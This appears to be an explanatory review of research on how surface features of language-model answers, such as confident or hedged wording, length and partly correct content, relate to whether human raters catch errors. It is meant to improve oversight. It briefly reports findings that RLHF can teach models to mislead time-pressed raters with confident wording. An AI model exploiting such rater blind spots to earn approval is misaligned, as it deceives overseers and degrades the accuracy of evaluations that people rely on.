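# Surface features that predict whether human raters catch errors in model outputs

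## What it means for a rater to catch an error, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to users. Some of these replies contain errors. A *rater* is anyone whom a company or researcher pays or asks to judge samples of a model's output, either to evaluate the model or to produce data for training it.

Raters miss many errors. Some of these misses correlate with *surface features*, or cues, which are properties that anyone can see without checking whether the content is true, such as length, tone, layout and the presence of citations. For practical purposes, a subject the rater doesn't know is also a cue, since nobody has to check the answer to notice it. If cues correlate reliably with misses, a developer could guess which errors raters will miss and send those outputs to someone better able to check them.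 This correlation is also a hazard, because developers use raters' verdicts to train models.

### What raters do, and where their verdicts go

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Under one instruction guide, an excellent reply should "provide helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Accuracy is therefore one of several requirements, and a contractor could follow the guide in good faith while spending little time checking facts. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

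Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google's contractor GlobalLogic has hired thousands of raters in the United States. Google says its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but do not directly change its models. In the same article, one rater describes being pressured to work faster while she handled medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Time pressure matters because raters need minutes to check a claim but can see a response's length and tone at once.

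When raters' verdicts are used in training, the usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers collect verdicts on a set of outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score a rater would give, because paying people to judge every output would cost too much. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what the reward model predicts. Because training raises the reward model's prediction, an error that raters regularly approve can earn as much reward as a correct answer, or more if the wrong answer reads better.

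### Preferences, error labels and stated confidence

Much of the data on raters consists of *preference labels*, which record which of two outputs a rater judged better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, look at the outputs of two models and pick one. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on such choices. Raters can state a preference without looking for errors. The label is the same whether a rater notices a wrong date in the longer answer but chooses it anyway because it covers more ground, or chooses it without having read the dates. So a finding that people prefer long answers does not show that length hides errors from them, though it may be a reason to check whether it does.

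An *error label* is a judgment of whether an output contains a given kind of error. It can cover the whole output (right or wrong) or a particular passage. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model responses, two native speakers independently highlighted each passage they thought erroneous, marked it as cultural or linguistic, wrote an explanation and graded how serious it was. Passage-level labels take more work, but they show whether a rater found the real error. With a whole-output label, a rater who rejects a wrong answer because of a sentence that was actually fine is still counted as having caught the error.

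Researchers also ask people how much they trust an output or how confident they are in it. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate the chance that an output was correct, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. A rater can move from 75% to 100% without changing the verdict, so a cue could raise average confidence without causing people to miss any more errors. The ratings also depend on incentives. Wen and colleagues designed the bonus scheme in the programming task to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the responses as true probabilities.

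Researchers can tell directly whether a rater caught an error only by comparing the rater's error label with a *gold label*, the reference verdict on whether the output is correct. Preferences and stated trust are indirect and sometimes misleading evidence.

### Miss rate and false trust

Once there are gold labels, each verdict falls into one of four groups: flagging a wrong output, accepting a wrong output, flagging a right output, or accepting a right output. The *miss rate* is the number of wrong outputs that raters accept divided by the total number of wrong outputs. *False trust* is the same number divided by the total number of accepted outputs.

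The names for these measures vary from paper to paper, and one of them can mislead. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate a "false positive rate" because they count "this output is correct" as the positive verdict. In detection research, where a positive means an error was detected, a false positive is the opposite mistake of flagging a correct output. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses "misjudgment" for the miss rate. In its experiment, false trust was highest when people saw an answer alone, while the miss rate was highest when a one-sided argument came with the answer.

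False trust also depends on how many of the outputs were wrong. If a model improves and raters do not change, false trust falls because there are fewer errors to accept. A false-trust figure from an experiment in which half the answers were wrong therefore does not apply to a model that errs one time in twenty. The miss rate does not inherently depend on how often the model errs, but it may change if the remaining errors are the subtle ones.

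### Sensitivity and criterion

Neither measure explains why an error got through. A rater may have been unable to tell the wrong output from a right one, or may have suspected an error but let it pass. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s in work on how people detect faint stimuli, distinguishes these two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who check AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a detection task, which goes wrong when overseers lack the attention, motivation or training to notice evidence of a problem.

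The theory pictures the rater's impression of an output as a quantity that varies. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression of wrongness on average, but the two groups overlap: some right answers look odd, and some wrong ones look fine. The rater flags an output when the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and so expresses how much evidence the rater wants before objecting. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the rater flags and F the share of right outputs that the rater flags. Then

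d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A rater who flags 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones therefore has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag outputs. The miss rate is 1 − H, so it depends on both sensitivity and criterion.

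A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Raters judge 100 wrong and 100 right answers in plain wording. Comparable raters then judge the same content in assertive wording.

| | Plain wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Right answers flagged, of 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 55% |
| False trust | 31% (40 of 130 accepted) | 36% (55 of 151 accepted) |
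| Verdicts that are correct | 75% | 70.5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.94 |

For the plain answers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 1.53. For the assertive answers, the two values are −0.13 and −1.75, so d' is 1.62. With 100 answers of each kind, a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

Assertive wording made the raters less willing to object, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. They flagged fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones, in roughly the proportion one would expect if they had only begun to require more evidence before objecting. Judging by the miss rate or the share of correct verdicts, one would wrongly conclude that they had become worse at telling right from wrong.

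If the raters instead flag 45 of the wrong assertive answers but still flag 10 of the right ones, the miss rate is again 55%, but d' drops to about 1.2. Here the raters have lost some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two situations probably call for different remedies. New instructions, or pay that rewards justified objections, might reduce reluctance to flag errors, whereas poor discrimination needs more time, better tools or a rater who knows the subject. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers cannot distinguish the two, because it has no right answers from which to calculate F.

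False trust depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong. If the raters in the same example saw 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones, their false trust would be 4.7% for plain wording and 6.0% for assertive wording, compared with 31% and 36% in the table. Their miss rates, sensitivity and criterion would not change.

The formulas assume that the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves of equal width. If they don't, a change in criterion alone can shift d' somewhat. The formulas also can't be used directly when a rater flags none of the right outputs or all of the wrong ones, since z has no finite value at 0 or 1. This happens often when each person judges only a handful of items. Researchers then adjust the shares slightly away from 0 or 1, as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper that uses the same formulas,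 does for participants with no false alarms.

### Features that go with misses and features that cause them

If a study finds a higher miss rate for long answers than for short ones, length may be the cause. Alternatively, models may write longer answers to hard questions, and raters may miss more errors on hard questions regardless of length. The difference may not matter for prediction, since length will predict misses as long as the association holds. It does matter to anyone who plans to shorten answers so that raters catch more errors, because shortening them won't help if difficulty is the cause.

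Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked through this problem for reward models. The obvious method is to average the scores of responses that have some attribute, average the scores of those that lack it, and subtract. Their example is sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the subtraction picks up typos and formatting too, and it can produce a large "effect of sentiment" for a reward model that is wholly insensitive to sentiment. What a researcher wants is the average treatment effect,

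E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where X is the prompt, Y(1) is the response with the attribute, Y(0) is the same response without it, and R is the score. For error detection, R would be whether a rater accepts a wrong output. The difficulty is that Y(1) and Y(0) must match in everything else, and only one of them normally exists.

Researchers can rewrite an answer to produce a second version that differs in one attribute, and many now have a language model do it. Reber and colleagues told their model to change only one attribute, but the rewrites also differed in tone, length and grammar. OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whichever attribute it was told to change. Comparing a hesitant answer with its assertive rewrite would then measure the effect of corrected spelling as well as assertiveness.

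Reber and colleagues address this by having the model rewrite the answer twice, first from hesitant to assertive and then back to hesitant. The researcher compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. The model has corrected typos in both, so the corrections cancel out. The proof that this works assumes that the rewrite's side effects do not depend on its direction, and that they add to the score separately from the attribute under study. They tested the method on reward models, not people. The second assumption seems less likely to hold for human raters, since flawless spelling may well count for more in an answer that already sounds authoritative. Reber and colleagues also note that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it where it is present, so an experiment that makes plain answers assertive does not show the effect of toning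 down assertive ones.

In error-detection studies, rewriting the tone of a claim can change whether it is true. If a bridge opened in 1933, "the bridge opened in 1932" is wrong, but "the bridge opened in the early 1930s, probably 1932" is arguably right. Hedging a wrong answer may therefore correct it, so a fair comparison requires checking the gold label again after the rewrite.

### When the gold label is wrong

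Some gold labels are more reliable than others. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), an experiment on response length with 24 participants, planted errors by altering the final conclusion of an answer and leaving the reasoning before it intact. The researchers therefore knew where each planted error was, but they tested only one kind of error, which may not resemble the ones that models make unaided. Wen and colleagues used existing references. For questions about long passages, three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct choice. For programs, the reference was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

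When people must find the errors in ordinary model output, the reference set of errors tends to be incomplete. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) studies claims in model output that the source text does not support. It started from DeFacto, an existing dataset in which annotators had explained the errors they found. Only 25% of those explanations were usable as written, 27% needed difficult work by experts, and the explanations often omitted errors altogether. To fill the gaps, the researchers had a language model propose more candidate errors and then reviewed each one, though they sometimes could not decide whether a candidate was an error. JuICE used model suggestions for the same reason and kept a span only if every human validator agreed that it was wrong. Requiring unanimity keeps doubtful errors out of the reference set, but it may also discard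 real errors that one validator failed to recognize.

When the gold labels miss an error, a rater who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm, and a rater who overlooks it is scored as correct. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 records in which models' answers had been marked incorrect. Most of the disagreements were the model's mistakes, but a significant portion were the annotators', and in a few cases both were wrong. The review did not cover cases where model and annotators agreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed.

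Mistakes that raters share with the people who write the gold labels are a particular concern in studies of surface features. If confident prose leads both groups to miss the same errors, those errors are never counted, and the study will understate how much confident prose reduces error detection. Mistakes in the gold labels that correlate with a surface feature bias the estimate of its effect, whereas random mistakes mostly add noise.

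Another problem is that some verdicts recorded as human may have come from a model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of the thousands of contractors working to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Testing whether a language model can predict human misses on such data would partly test whether one model can predict another.

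## Assertive and hedged wording

A writer can *hedge* a claim with phrases such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure, but", or assert it with phrases such as "definitely" and "I'm certain". Much of the evidence that tone affects error labels comes from one experiment in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023).

They used five models of that year: two sizes of Cohere's Command, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B Chat. The models summarized news articles, turned product specifications into descriptions, and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included an extra instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. A third was to use short, simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms. Including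 a baseline set with no extra instruction, there were 1,500 outputs.

Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, marked errors of several types, and rated how assertive and complex the wording was. The instructions asked the error raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and since median pay was over £13 an hour, a typical rater probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. The three researchers also labelled 300 examples of each error type as a reference.

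| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

These figures exclude refusals, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded rates. For outputs that misstated something in the prompt, the gap also widened with assertiveness, from 6.0 to 10.3 to 16.7 points.

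### Did the raters miss more errors?

Hosking and colleagues conclude that raters trust assertive outputs more and are less likely to spot the errors in them. I think the figures support a weaker claim.

The published comparison does not match the crowd's flags to the researchers' flags output by output, so the gap is a difference between two error rates, not a miss rate. The gap is 17 points wider for assertive outputs than for cautious ones; 12 of those points come from the researchers finding more errors and only 5 from the crowd flagging fewer. If the crowd had flagged the same 5% of outputs regardless of tone, the gap would still have widened by 12 points.

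The researchers' percentages also come from a small sample. They are consistent with 6 wrong outputs out of 48 cautious ones and 14 out of 57 assertive ones, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. The fall in the crowd's rate, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more reliable because it is based on several hundred outputs.

The flagging rates put a rough upper limit on the share of errors that raters caught. If every flagged output had been wrong, raters would have caught about 57% of the wrong cautious outputs, 21% of the wrong baseline outputs and 9% of the wrong assertive ones. Even as an upper limit, 9% is low. The 57% figure could be far too high, since hedged wording may lead raters to flag correct outputs.

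The inference has other problems. The researchers knew their hypothesis and could not label an output without seeing its tone, and they say that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the content of the outputs. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B under the cautious instruction said it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues attribute the lower error rate of cautious outputs to their tendency to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction. Excluding them made the remaining outputs easier to judge, but the cautious and assertive outputs then no longer answered the same set of prompts. The conclusions changed little when the researchers included the refusals.

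Some of the extra factual flags on cautious outputs may also reflect a poor overall impression rather than their tone. In an earlier round with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues included some that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Irrelevant material was also more common in the cautious outputs. The crowd and the researchers each judged 14.6% of them to contain some, compared with 3.9% (crowd) and 5.3% (researchers) of the assertive ones.

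The results for repetition support the same conclusion. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive outputs and the crowd in 1.2%. Spotting a repeated phrase takes no outside knowledge, so the gap can't be explained by raters believing that confident writers know their facts, but it could be explained by a good overall impression of the output. However, the 10.5% is only about six outputs.

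Complex wording showed no such effect. The crowd's factual error rate did not differ significantly between simple and complex outputs, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones, which narrowed the gap between their rate and the crowd's. Raters also perceived simple outputs as less assertive, so the experiment did not fully separate complexity from assertiveness. The experiment does not support the idea that difficult language hides factual errors, but it could have missed a small effect.

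### What raters prefer

Tone is more clearly associated with preference. Hosking and colleagues found that an output's quality score correlated with its ratings for assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). They could not say whether assertiveness raises the score or good answers sound more assertive. Factual errors had little effect on scores. In the earlier round, a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. If developers train on such scores, models may become more assertive as a side effect.

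Raters seem to dislike hedges more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched several datasets of preference labels for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen texts. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, and raters somewhat preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. The differences are small, and the study did not compare different wordings of the same answer. If models hedge more when they are wrong, some of the apparent dislike of hedges is a justified dislike of wrong answers.

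### When confidence is evidence

A rater who can't check a claim may reasonably consider how confidently the writer makes it. People who know a subject usually hedge less about it. How much this should count follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of being right, given the wording = prior odds × P(wording | right) / P(wording | wrong)

If right and wrong answers sound alike, the last ratio is 1 and the wording is worthless as evidence.

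Zhou and colleagues tested both conditions in a game. Players saw 50 questions about obscure capital cities, each with an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up. Each version had 25 players, though the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

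In one version, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong. Players relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time, and they made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. When the misleading early answers were instead hedged but right, players made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds.

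Raters rarely get such feedback, so the cue's value depends on how models word their answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-option questions, the confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. Confident wording was some evidence that an answer was right, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and recorded their unprompted hedges. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By the formula above, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.45, while the absence of a hedge multiplies them by only 1.18. About 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, compared with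 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones.

A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but only about one answer in six contained one, and three quarters of the wrong answers had none. Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail removed, such as the name of the person it was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise had to guess. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, but the difference was not significant.

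Nearly all the unhedged wrong answers were plain statements, without words like "definitely". The absence of such words does little to protect raters. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

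A model's rating of its own confidence is only a weak guide to whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know." The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would later show its answer than whether the answer was right, and the same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

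The probabilities that the first four models assigned to the answer options did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. These probabilities can therefore contain information about likely errors that a model's stated confidence leaves out, but raters don't normally see them. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, whose wording may match correctness more closely. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating confident wording for the specific task before treating it as a probability. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found more hedges in models' Japanese than in their English, so a hedge may be weaker evidence of error in one language than in the other.

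### Adding hedges to a fixed answer

When researchers add a hedge and change nothing else, people mostly become more willing to reject answers, including correct ones. The cleanest evidence comes from a study of 404 people answering eight yes-or-no medical questions (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*). Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same, so the hedge did not affect whether it was correct.

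In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picked one. The participants then chose whether to accept the pick. One group saw precise descriptions of the chosen pieces without hedges. For a second group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong picks and none of the right ones. For a third, they added hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high. In this study, that uncertainty separated right picks from wrong ones no better than chance.

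The last two columns below give sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), calculated from the published rates. These values are approximate because the rates are averages over people.

| Task and wording | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first-person group: unhedged answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Medical, first-person group: hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
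| Medical, impersonal group: unhedged answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Medical, impersonal group: hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Puzzle: no hedges | 42.9% | 21.4% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Puzzle: hedges on wrong picks only | 63.6% | 26.3% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Puzzle: hedges from the model's uncertainty | 49.8% | 39.9% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In every comparison, the hedges lowered the criterion, meaning people needed less evidence to object. In the medical task, people caught more errors as a result, but their sensitivity stayed the same with first-person hedges and, if anything, fell with impersonal ones. Within each group, overall accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers.

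In the puzzle results, the effect of hedges on sensitivity depended on where they were placed. The researchers hedged either picks they knew were wrong or picks the model was uncertain about, and both methods lowered the criterion by the same amount. Sensitivity rose with the first method because each hedge marked an error. With the second, acceptance of the hedged picks fell from 57% to 41% when the pick was wrong and from 87% to 49% when it was right. Discrimination was lower than with no hedges, but these groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

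In the medical experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges on some answers got 72.8% of all questions right, against 63.9% for a group that saw the same answers with no hedges. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to questions the AI got wrong, with no loss on those it got right. Yet the first-person group was nearly as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with everything. They also reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and a search can give people grounds to reject an answer they only suspected was wrong. People who never saw the AI's answers did about as well as the first-person group, at 74.2%.

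However, signs of uncertainty don't always lead people to check an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar medical task with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o mini, but showed uncertainty through scores or highlighting instead of hedges. No display improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and attaching a score to each reasoning step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Some participants apparently relied on the scores instead of checking. Raters with only a few minutes for each pair of outputs may treat hedges the same way.

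## Length and the share of correct statements

A rater with three minutes can check most of the statements in a short answer but only a few of those in a long one, so a single error may be easier to miss in a long answer. A rater who notices the error may still accept the answer because the rest is right.

### Partial checking and averaging

Suppose an answer contains one false statement, and a rater checks four statements at random and always recognizes a false one. The rater finds the error 80% of the time (4/5) if the answer has 5 statements, but only 20% (4/20) if it has 20.

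Suppose instead that the rater averages, accepting an answer if it seems at least 80% true. The rater would reject a 3-sentence answer with one false sentence, which is 67% true, but accept a 10-sentence answer with one false sentence, which is 90% true. The rater might accept the longer answer even knowing which sentence is false.

In both examples the longer answer still has only one error. Length matters much less if errors increase in proportion to it, so it mainly makes isolated errors harder to catch. When 4 of 20 statements are false, a rater who checks four at random finds at least one false statement 62% of the time, compared with 80% when 1 of 5 is false. A rater who averages over the statements treats these two answers alike, since both are 80% true.

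More time would help raters who check only part of an answer, while raters who judge an answer by its share of correct statements need a clearer rule about what to reject. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by asking raters who accepted a wrong answer to mark any false statements in it. Those who judged by the share of correct statements would mark the error, while those who checked only part of the answer usually wouldn't.

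Some evidence suggests that people check selectively. Respondents to a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did not verify AI answers consistently or systematically. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people given an AI explanation to help them judge an answer relied on the answer more when it was a list or summary. The researchers suggest that these participants were avoiding the effort of checking.

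*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people as they fact-checked an article about films against a dataset. The researchers wrote the article and planted six claims in it: three true, two misleading and one that the data could not settle. Participants gave 4 to 11 verdicts each, and sessions averaged 24 minutes for six verdicts. Seven participants never called a claim misleading. Three of those seven approved every claim they judged, with an average confidence of at least 6.67 out of 7.

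Some of these participants let an AI tool pick which claims to check, and others scanned for numbers, superlatives and comparisons. Scanning this way would catch more errors than random checking if errors tend to be in the figures, but fewer if they are in unremarkable sentences. The study used only one article, so it doesn't show how length affects which claims people check.

### Do raters accept summaries that are mostly right?

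Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported sentences score 0, the summary's score under this rule is its lowest sentence score. A rater who averages would instead use the mean. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence would score 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging.

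In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether a summary's existing label correlates better with the minimum or the mean of judgments on its sentences. They used four benchmarks that label each summary as a whole, and had five open-weight models judge every sentence against the source. Each model's row in the table gives the correlation with the minimum first, then with the mean.

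| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
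| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |
| Summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges flagged a sentence | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged sentences that manual review confirmed as unsupported | 10 of 13 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 27 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels resemble an average more than the strict rule.

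This inference depends on how often the judges are wrong. With a perfect judge, the labels of a strict rater would match the minimum exactly, for a correlation of 1. Their correlation with the mean would be

√[M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))]

where M is the number of sentences and p is the probability that a sentence is supported. For three sentences and p = 0.9, this is 0.95. Even a strict rater's labels therefore track the mean closely, and errors by the judge can easily reverse the order. One mistaken flag sets the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. A judge that errs on 10% of sentences would flag at least one sentence in 57% of entirely correct eight-sentence summaries.

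Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the judges' error rate could be before a strict rater would look like an averaging one. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would reverse the order. They then labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark and found judge error rates between 10% and 29%, each under the limit for its benchmark. But these samples were small, and on AggreFact-CNN the 95% interval for every judge extends past 17.5%. The calculation also assumes that the sentences in a summary are right or wrong independently of each other, and that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often. The second assumption is doubtful because the prompt told the judges to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt.

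The split results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that those raters followed the strict rule. The minimum and the mean can differ only on summaries that mix supported and unsupported sentences, which made up 28% of the AggreFact-CNN sample. Zhang and colleagues simulated raters who accept a summary when at least half of its sentences are supported. With a perfect judge, the mean's correlation on AggreFact-CNN was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's when 60% of the labels came from such raters. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels came from them.

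The benchmarks with uniform results have more serious problems. Nobody rated the summaries in HaluEval. Half are reference summaries taken from a news dataset and assumed to be faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half with deliberate errors. Unsupported sentences in the references contradict that assumption, but they can't be used to measure how well raters catch errors.

In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only about 4% of the sampled summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences, so most of the mean's advantage probably comes from judge error. Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum, which accepts a summary if any sentence is supported. On AggreFact-Other, it matched the labels better than the mean did for two of the five judges, even though no sensible rater would use this rule.

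Many of the remaining labels come from annotators who marked individual errors, and the benchmark rejected any summary with a mark. Annotators could not mark an error and still accept the summary, so those who marked nothing in a flawed summary presumably overlooked the error.

The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues read up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged a sentence. They confirmed that at least half of the flagged sentences in each benchmark were unsupported. One summary labeled "faithful" had Barcelona leading by six points, but according to the source, the manager was six games from winning the title. Another included a "click here" line from a web page.

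For benchmarks other than HaluEval, the share of accepted summaries that all five judges flagged roughly indicates false trust, though it leaves out any error that even one judge missed. This share doesn't rise with summary length across benchmarks. It is 7% for DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries, and 40% for AggreFact-Other, which has the shortest. The benchmarks differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length.

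An additional analysis used human labels for single sentences. A model split about 10,000 of these sentences into roughly five claims each, and the five judges checked every claim. The mean beat the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. This analysis avoids the problem of unrated summaries, but the researchers did not measure how often the judges were wrong about individual claims. When the researchers reviewed 20 accepted sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed an error in only nine. One error was a resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, which a rater seems more likely to have missed than to have noticed and tolerated.

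Even with perfect judges, a better match to the mean would not prove that raters average over sentences. A rater who checks one sentence at random accepts a summary with a probability equal to its share of correct sentences, which is the mean, so partial checking and averaging would produce similar correlations. The study gives good evidence that accepted summaries contain local errors, but weak evidence about why people accept them.

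### Longer explanations of the same answer

A longer summary contains more statements that could be wrong, but an explanation can become longer without changing the answer it supports. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied the second case in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

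In one experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

In another study, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The third and shortest length had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty. The researchers balanced the styles across questions, so participants could not tell from length or wording whether an answer was right.

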